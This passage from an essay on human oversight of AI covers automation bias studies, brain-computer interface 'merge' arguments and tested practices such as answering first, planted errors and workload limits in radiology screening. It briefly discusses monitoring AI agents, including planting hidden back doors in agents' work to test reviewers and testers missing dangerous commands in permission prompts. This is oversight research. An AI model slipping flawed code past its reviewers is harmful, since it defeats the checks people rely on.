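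The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. For every 100 puzzles the assistant got wrong, people in the first experiment consulted it on about 53 and adopted its answer on about 42, yet they solved only about 14 fewer than people working alone. They would probably have got roughly two-thirds of those 42 wrong anyway, as expected when the assistant offers the answer that already tempts people.

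Surrendering can also pay. If the assistant is right in a share a of cases, access to it helps the people in the first experiment as long as

71.0a + 31.5(1 − a) > 45.8,

or when a is above about 36%. Even this assistant, which was wrong about half the time by design, left them slightly better off on average. For people with pay and feedback, who were better at the puzzles, the threshold rises to about 53%. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is statistically superior.

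Palermos's account requires people to notice when the tool fails, and the results are less reassuring on this point. People did notice to some extent in the first experiment, where they rejected 20.2% of the assistant's wrong answers and only 7.3% of its right ones. But access to the assistant raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, their confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles the assistant got right and those it got wrong, whereas people relying on their own memory would often have felt at least slight doubt.

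In all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to use the assistant or to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow its wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the second.

Pay and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers, though, and the effects of pay and feedback can't be separated in this experiment. Participants also learned their results within seconds, whereas a loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant seldom finds out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay the loan.

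## Would linking AI to the brain keep people in the loop?

Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat window to consult their assistant. Several companies want to remove that step with brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that turn brain activity into commands for a machine and sometimes send signals back to the brain. Some of their founders also argue that people will need such a link to stay involved in what AI does.

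### The argument for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he gave slow human communication as a reason. He claimed that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.) He said a person would be like a tree to an AI that communicates at terabits per second. Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to bring people and AI closer together by increasing bandwidth, the amount of information they can exchange each second.

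Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason in *The Merge*. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" because humans and superhuman AI would otherwise compete for dominance like two species. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which started with $252 million. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, says in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that people will have to find a way to use very capable AI to "understand things better". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) instead emphasises giving people "a more direct way to express intent".

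Together, these statements suggest an argument:

1. People drop out of decisions because they exchange information with machines too slowly.
2. A direct link to the brain would remove that limit.
3. Anyone who exchanges information fast enough takes part in the decision.
4. So people linked to AI would remain participants.

None of the founders lays out this argument in these steps, and some of their remarks don't fit it well. Musk suggests that humans might serve as a "source of will", with AI working to satisfy their drives. But a person can supply a goal and have no part in deciding how to reach it. Altman thinks the merge has already begun, through phones and social media feeds, and says he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms. By that description, merging can leave a person with less control than before.

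### How present interfaces work

An interface first has to record brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) does this without surgery, using electrodes on the scalp, but the signal is weak and noisy. Implanted electrodes require surgery but sit next to the neurons. *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE magazine profile (not Altman's essay of the same title), describes how Noland Arbaugh received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement.

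Software then decodes the recording. In a speech implant described in the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, the system has 192 channels and counts how often the neurons near each electrode fire every 50 milliseconds. One network turns the counts into probabilities for speech sounds, and a language model turns those into sentences. The system produces 62 words per minute and gets about one word in four wrong. It reads the brain's attempt to move the mouth, not the person's private thoughts, so the essay compares the decoder to a repair of the broken wire between intention and action.

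Other devices stimulate the brain. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease by sending current through electrodes deep inside it. Older stimulators deliver the same pulses all day, but adaptive ones measure a brain rhythm associated with the symptoms and adjust the current within about ten milliseconds. Engineers call this a closed loop because the device measures the effect of its action and responds to it. The patient's brain is part of that loop, but the patient is not "in the loop" in the sense of deciding on each adjustment.

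All this is still some way from what the founders have in mind. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by November 2026, when American regulators let the company start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. Merge Labs hopes to read much more of the brain with ultrasound, using proteins that make neurons' activity easier to detect. According to Core Memory, no existing gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

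### Is the channel too slow?

Musk's figure of one bit per second comes from counting tokens, which are words or parts of words. A day has 86,400 seconds, and nobody produces that many tokens in a day. But a word usually carries several bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, so anyone who talks for more than 37 minutes a day exceeds Musk's average. That average also includes sleep, when people aren't supervising automated systems.

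People's speed during a task is a more useful measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that activities as different as typing and remembering run at around 10 bits per second. This rate counts only choices that change the result, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. Other researchers contest the figure. People read faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second, but their comprehension suffers above that rate.

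Musk hopes for a link of a megabit per second, which would carry in one second as much as a person reads in six to ten hours. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* estimates that the eyes already send the brain roughly ten million bits per second. Conscious processing handles about 40 bits per second at most. On these figures, the limit comes after information reaches the brain, so an implant that bypassed the eyes would not raise it.

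mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, makes a similar objection by comparing humans with bonobos. The two species have much the same eyes, ears and hands, so their different abilities must come from the way their brains are organised: "A bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." This is a good reply to anyone who expects extra channels to make people cleverer. It is less effective against Musk's narrower hope that people could keep up a conversation with AI, though a conversation also requires them to follow what the other side means.

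Matt Angle, who works for the implant maker Paradromics, accepts that human behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second but still wants high-resolution implants. Angle argues in *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* that human experience includes rich sensation and full control of a body, as well as the transfer of information. That is a strong reason to build implants for people who have lost sensation or movement, but rich sensation and body control would not help a bank clerk with a credit score.

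Musk notes that one word can convey as much as ten if the listener already has the idea behind it, which partly undermines the case for more bandwidth. A radiologist therefore takes in more from a short report than a layperson does, and training can increase how much a person absorbs without surgery. Musk also concedes that having to compress a thought may help people find what matters in it, and he expects faster links to make them more verbose. People who supervise AI agents already have more text than they can read.

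In the other direction, an overseer often has very little to send. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. If p is the share approved, the average information in an answer is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to about 0.2 bits. A faster way to say yes would not have helped Anthropic's testers notice the dangerous commands.

Some people do drop out of the loop because they can't communicate fast enough. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that most communication aids for people with severe speech disorders allow 10 to 15 words per minute, far below the speed of ordinary conversation.

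### Would a faster link carry reasons?

Suppose a future implant could make a doctor feel certain that a patient has a blood clot. The doctor would have the answer sooner but, like Mr Truetemp with his temperatures, would not know why it was right.

The link could also send the evidence. But when Alpöge released 17 million lines of proof, mathematicians were held up because they lacked the ideas they needed to understand it, not because it took too long to arrive. If a line averages 50 characters, a one-megabit-per-second link would carry the whole file in about two hours, and they could already download it faster than that.

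A device could still help people understand, as Blania hopes. Chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero through practice, and an interface could be valuable if it made such practice more effective, for instance by detecting when a learner is confused. People would still need time to learn with its help.

### A copilot that infers the goal

An interface also has to work out what a person wants, and OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested such a system, described in UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). Four people wore EEG caps, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for half a second. In the other they used a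 robotic arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

An AI copilot helped with both. It combined the decoded brain signal with information about the surroundings, the demands of the task and the person's recent movements (Hart, 2025, *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*). The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that, with the copilot, the unimpaired participants hit cursor targets at 2.1 times their unaided rate and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times his. He also moved all four blocks in about six and a half minutes, which he could not do without the copilot.

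Context can outweigh the brain signal. Suppose the signal favours the red block over the blue one by 3 to 2, but the arm is already heading for the blue block, and when that happens people want the blue one four times out of five. The combined odds for red are 3/2 × 1/4, or 3 to 8, so a system that combined the evidence this way would choose blue. It would usually be right, but it would be wrong most often about someone who had changed their mind or wanted something unusual.

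In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says he thinks the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". He also notes that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not resemble daily life. The sample was also selective, because the engineers tested two more people with paraplegia for a day but did not continue with them when their attempted leg movements produced no clear EEG signal.

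### Who moved the block?

The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) helps to separate the person's contribution from the copilot's. The person steered the arm around the table. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or a target, the copilot lowered it and gripped or released the block. The supplement also gives results for a simpler test, in which each trial involved moving one block.

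| Participant | Trials with and without copilot | Successes without | Successes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 32 each | 0 | 10 |
| Unimpaired, first | 32 each | 10 | 25 |
| Unimpaired, second | 16 each | 3 | 8 |
| Unimpaired, third | 32 each | 12 | 30 |

The paralysed participant's brain signals must have contributed to the ten successes, even though the participant never succeeded without the copilot. The copilot could not have known by itself which block to move. If each trial called for one of four blocks and one of four targets, guessing would succeed on average once in 16 trials, or twice in 32, which is far less than ten.

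The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit like this by averaging what each partner adds when joining first and when joining second. The paralysed participant adds nothing alone and 8 successes when joining a guessing copilot, which averages to 4. The copilot adds 2 alone and 10 when joining the participant, which averages to 6. For the first unimpaired participant, the same calculation gives the person 16.5 successes and the copilot 8.5. The same software therefore gets 60% of the credit with the paralysed participant and 34% with the unimpaired one.

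These shares measure performance, not who is responsible for a mistake. In one of the paralysed participant's early four-block runs, the arm picked up the wrong block. The engineers' rule then chose between blocks by their distance and the direction of the decoded movement, so the error could have come from a noisy signal, the rule, or both. The participant could see the wrong block in the gripper and correct the mistake, which probably mattered a great deal. The review reports a 93% success rate for him in the four-block task, where people could undo errors, compared with 10 out of 32 when a trial ended as soon as he had put a block down.

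### Feeling in control

Outsiders can calculate shares of credit, but the person using the device can judge only from experience. Psychologists call the experience of causing one's own actions the sense of agency. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* distinguishes an immediate feeling of control during an action from a later judgement about who caused it. The judgement also draws on beliefs and context, so it can differ from the feeling.

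In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, seven people used a commercial EEG headset to control a computer by imagining movements. All reported only partial or low control, and they attributed some of the results to the computer. "I'm just not sure if sometimes the computer didn't do it," one said. Such doubts are uncomfortable, but they help oversight because they give users a reason to check what the computer did.

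A better copilot might remove people's doubt about who steered the arm without changing the machine's share of the control. If the arm always goes where they want, no failed movement makes them wonder. According to *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface*, highly autonomous earlier systems outperformed direct control by brain signals, but users preferred to have more control themselves. But more autonomy can make the work less tiring, as *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* points out, so a person might reasonably want full control in the morning and more help by evening.

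Stimulators that adjust themselves raise a harder problem because the patient starts no action to compare with the result. They could strengthen or weaken a patient's sense of agency. Someone whose hand stops shaking may feel more in control because the hand now does what they intend. But if an adjustment lifts a patient's mood, they may feel less in control because they cannot tell whether the change came from the device, good news or their own effort. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that the constant stimulation of older devices can also alter mood, and that adaptive stimulation can reduce such side effects, so older devices are not a neutral baseline for comparison.

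A patient's feelings about the device don't show how well it works. A patient can feel fully in control while the software drifts from the settings doctors tested, or feel invaded by a stimulator that is working correctly. Clinics therefore need to ask patients how they feel and also check what the device has been doing.

### External tools and integrated technology compared

The table compares screening software and similar tools with devices linked to a person's brain.

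| Question | External tool | Integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person notice its contribution? | Usually, because its answer appears separately from their own | Often not, because its help arrives as part of their own movement or mood |
| Can they inspect it? | Partly, by comparing the answer with the same evidence | Rarely while it acts, though specialists can study records later |
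| Can they refuse it? | Yes, before acting on it | Only if designers add a step for that, or by switching the device off |
| What can they do without it? | The whole task, if they have kept up the skill | Sometimes only what they could do before they had it, which may be very little |
| Who controls its updates? | The supplier, though a user can often delay an update or change supplier | The manufacturer and clinic, and changing supplier may require surgery |

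External tools are better for oversight on most of these points, but they lose much of that advantage if the software decides what a person sees or the person has lost the skill to work without it. People can also sometimes refuse integrated technology. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the participant thought of a phrase and then confirmed it, a step that keeps the speaker in the loop for each phrase. A stimulator that reacts in milliseconds leaves no time for confirmation, so the patient can at most agree to limits beforehand.

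Software updates are harder to control when the device is inside the body. A hospital that distrusts a new version of its screening software may be able to keep the old one. But brain signals change over time, and in the experiments reported in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, researchers calibrated each participant's decoder every day. A patient who refused all changes might soon have a decoder that no longer worked. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* reports that American regulators require manufacturers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may change on their own and which need new authorisation. It also proposes keeping every earlier version so that a clinician can go back to one that worked. The clinician could then correct a bad update, but the patient would still depend on someone else to do it.

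Integration works much better for people who cannot speak or move. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Over nearly two years, he used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. It would be absurd to tell him to use an external tool because it is easier to inspect, since the implant is what lets him take part in decisions at all. He also lost no skills to the implant, only to the disease.

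He can oversee the decoder unusually well because he knows what he was trying to say. He marked 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct, but not the other 14,600 or so. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI doesn't already know the right answer to check it against, and an implant would not provide it.

An implant can also leave the AI outside the person's thinking. Neuralink has shown a participant giving commands to the chatbot Grok by imagining speech, according to Yeni Akit's *Yapmadıkları bir bu kalmıştı! İnsan beyni yapay zekaya bağlandı* (2026). Grok is still an external tool, and the participant can question or ignore its answers. The implant gives this person roughly what a keyboard gives everyone else, and judging whether an answer is right is as hard for them as for anyone.

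## Practices that preserve human judgement

Most proposals for protecting human judgement concern how people work with AI, because no implant can yet show a person whether an AI's answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies for people who supervise agents, including breaks, planted errors and regular work without AI. Researchers have tested only some of them, with mixed results.

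### Recording an answer first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Without it, an AI's answer can anchor their judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

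Forcing people to pause or act before they see an AI's suggestion did fairly well in an early test. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some rounds people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button first. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% of the time across the three kinds of forcing. People without any AI found it 49% of the time.

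Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% against 56%), which implies that people also used the AI slightly less when it was right. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The three designs did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two.

A trial published in November 2026 tested, on its own, the practice of answering before seeing the AI's verdict. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50%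 and finally 0%. In the last block, the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half the physicians saw the AI's verdict first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the verdict and could change their minds.

The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who answered before seeing the AI's verdict did no better overall than those who saw it first, and in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65%. This gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. The initial answers of the physicians who answered first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they must have been changing correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's verdict. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become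 less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly.

Schlicker and colleagues noticed that the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that people who had heard the 96% figure took each disagreement as a sign that they had made a mistake.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, people with wrong advice did worse than people with none. Forcing recovered nearly half of that loss in the meal experiment and none of it in the heart-sound experiment. One likely reason is that the meals were easier to check. The AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone could see from the photograph that it had missed the rice. A physician who thinks they heard a faint murmur can't confirm it so easily. The heart-sound AI also came with an impressive accuracy figure and gave no reasons. Neither experiment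 tested these explanations, but they would also fit a third result. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That risk is also very hard to check on the spot.

When clinicians answer first, they can also influence the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. The clinicians scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the two orders was not significant. But when the AI had read the clinician's answer, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it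 had not. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have answered.

The recorded answers may be most useful to someone who monitors the system. Suppose physicians alone are right in a share u of cases, the AI is right in a share a, and they make their mistakes independently. In a yes-or-no task they then disagree in a share

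u(1 − a) + (1 − u)a

of cases. If u is 80%, disagreement in the heart-sound trial would have risen from 26% in the first block to 44% in the second, 50% in the third and 80% in the last. A safety officer who followed this figure would have had good reason to investigate after the second block. When the AI answers first, nobody can calculate it, because the physicians' independent answers don't exist.

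### Hints instead of answers

A hint leaves part of the work to the person, so they get some practice. That may be partly why participants in Liu and colleagues' study did better on their own after asking for hints than after asking for answers.

Hints are less helpful than complete solutions for catching the AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewest when they saw all of it. A reader can check a complete solution line by line, but may have to follow a wrong hint for some time before noticing the error. So hints are probably better for trainees, who need practice, and complete solutions for reviewers, who need to find errors.

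### The best case for both options

An AI can also set out the evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person, as Miller proposed. Everett and colleagues tested a similar system. After the clinician and the AI had each analysed a case, the system listed the candidate diagnoses, who had suggested them, and the evidence for and against each one.

In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did not improve significantly. Doctors who used the new system did, even though the AI working alone scored about the same in both trials. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to how they organised the collaboration. That is plausible, but the trials involved different doctors, who were not randomly assigned to one system or the other.

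The AI's comments sometimes made clinicians' answers worse. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Cases also took ten to twelve minutes on average, which is reasonable for a puzzling patient but too long for a routine scan.

### Explaining AI-written code

A software team can require whoever submits AI-written code to explain it to a colleague. Trying to explain the code may show them that they understand it less well than they thought, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. No published trial seems to have tested whether this requirement helps programmers catch more errors in AI-written code.

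The closest evidence concerns how programmers check an agent's work when nobody asks for an explanation. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

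A colleague could learn which checks the programmer had made by asking for an explanation. But the programmer could just repeat the AI's account, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did when they justified their choices. A prediction is harder to copy from the AI, so the colleague could ask what the code will do with an empty file or two customers with the same name, then run it to check the answer.

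Better displays may not make people's judgements more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Planted errors

An institution can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, as airports already do. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes software that projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts.

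Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The evidence for this second use is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image.

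Measuring a catch rate accurately takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be from about 40% to 80%. Catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 50% to 70%. A hospital will usually have to combine results from a whole team to get a useful estimate.

A test that plants errors to check human reviewers also has to include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71. There were seven errors that no system found, and Litvak had created all seven by removing information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have a similar weakness, and a test made up only of visible mistakes would not reveal it. Litvak did not count false alarms and notes that nobody knows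 how well the planted errors match those in real papers. Hospitals that test their staff this way face both problems, and need to count how often staff wrongly override a correct recommendation as well as how many errors they catch.

AI companies could use the same test on the people who check their agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' work and counting those that neither automated monitors nor people find. According to the paper, no company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic did insert dangerous commands into its permission prompts, but only paid testers saw them.

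Planting errors is also a form of surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the results to judge staff, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to perform well on it. A hospital could reduce both risks by reporting results only for the team as a whole. It must also remove every planted case before anyone treats a patient because of it.

### Limits on workload

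Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks are meant to keep people from reviewing when they can no longer concentrate. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but the experiment did not test whether a break would have helped.

EU rules let baggage screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time, and that many airports would find longer sessions more practical. The 20-minute limit may be about right, but the research does not establish that it is.

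An employer can at least work out when a workload is impossible. If a proper check takes two minutes, a reviewer can do at most 240 in an eight-hour day, even without breaks. If the employer assigns 400 cases in a day, at least 160 will not get a proper check, however conscientious the reviewer is.

### Whole decisions instead of leftovers

An institution can start with the kinds of decisions people make well and give them those decisions in full, rather than leaving them whatever engineers cannot automate, as in the plants Bainbridge described. Research on when people and AI do better together than apart is part of the case for this approach.

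Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

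One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns. The AI was 73% accurate in each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss may have shrunk over time.

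Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers from the newer research on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI still did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

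In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that dividing the work helps, but it is a reason to run trials.

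A much larger trial, Sweden's MASAI, tested one way to divide the work in breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

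The detection rates and the reduction in workload come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
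| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in cancers found between screenings was not statistically significant, but the trial did show what it was designed to show, that AI did not make this rate much worse. Radiologists also did 44.2% fewer readings. Compared with a baseline of two readings per woman, this reduction implies that only about one examination in nine had a second reader.

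Each radiologist in this system still made a whole decision. However, the radiologists in the trial did far fewer readings and could see the score while doing them. A clinic that copied the system could therefore improve its results for years while its staff became less able to read without help. The trial did not test whether radiologists keep their skill, and nobody yet knows whether this decline happens.

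Giving people only the cases that software has not settled can help them spot what they are looking for. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software tagged 57% of scans as normal. If radiologists read only the rest, they would see cancers more than twice as often, and people are better at finding things that are less rare. However, the radiologists would get little practice in recognising normal scans.

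### Scheduled work without AI

Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that they keep the ability to evaluate its output. There seems to be no trial of such a schedule, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that it would work. If AI caused the fall in detection in that study, the doctors' regular days without AI did not prevent it.

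Unaided work may need feedback to be useful, since people learn little from a decision if they never find out whether it was right. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, suggest that doctors who use AI stethoscopes compare the machine's interpretation with what they hear themselves. This is an opinion they have not tested.

At the Swedish detection rates, a clinic that switched the AI off would also find 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women screened. It can avoid most of this loss by showing radiologists the AI's result only after they have read the scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score was above a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This found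 more cancers than conventional reading, and the radiologists still practised unaided on every scan, but the clinic saved no reading time.

### A week in a radiology team

Suppose six radiologists screen 1,000 women a week. Without AI, two of them read each scan, for a total of 2,000 readings. With the Swedish system, they would do about 1,116.

For 900 of the women, the team follows the Swedish system with one change. Before seeing the software's score, radiologists record whether they would call the woman back, and the clinic stores that answer. If it conflicts with the software's, a second radiologist looks at the scan. Someone outside the reading room tracks the rate of disagreement each week.

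In a single weekly session, two radiologists who cannot see the software's result read the other 100 women's scans. The software then acts as a third reader, as in ScreenTrustCAD.

Each week the clinic also plants twelve old scans with confirmed cancers. Six go into the unaided session, and six go into the ordinary sessions with a falsely low risk score to test whether radiologists abandon a correct first answer. Nobody reads for more than 30 minutes without a break. On Friday the team spends an hour reviewing the planted scans and the week's disagreements, and each radiologist explains what they saw before learning the outcome.

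This comes to about 1,216 readings, plus the second looks at disagreements. Even without counting those second looks, the team still does roughly a ninth of the readings that the Swedish system would have saved.

| Part of the routine | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Software chooses between one reader and two | A large randomised trial | The results will hold for this clinic and its software |
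| Radiologists answer first | Mixed results from other tasks | It will help with mammograms, and disagreement will reveal a failing system |
| Software reads last in one session | ScreenTrustCAD supports its accuracy | One session a week is enough to preserve skill |
| Planted scans | Airports use them to measure detection | Radiologists who catch planted cancers will also catch real ones |
| Breaks every 30 minutes | Very little | The number itself |
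| Friday review | Feedback and pay together helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles | Feedback a few days later will help experts |

The clinic needs planted scans because real cancers are too rare for it to measure skill quickly. At the Swedish rates, the unaided sessions would include only about 35 women with cancer in a year. With planted scans, the clinic would have about 100 results from each kind of session after 17 weeks.

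The clinic could then tell two problems apart. If radiologists find the planted cancers in the unaided session but drop correct answers after seeing a low score from the software, they are trusting it too much. If they miss more than they used to in both aided and unaided sessions, they may be losing skill or attention. The clinic could add a second unaided session each week and see whether their detection rate recovers.
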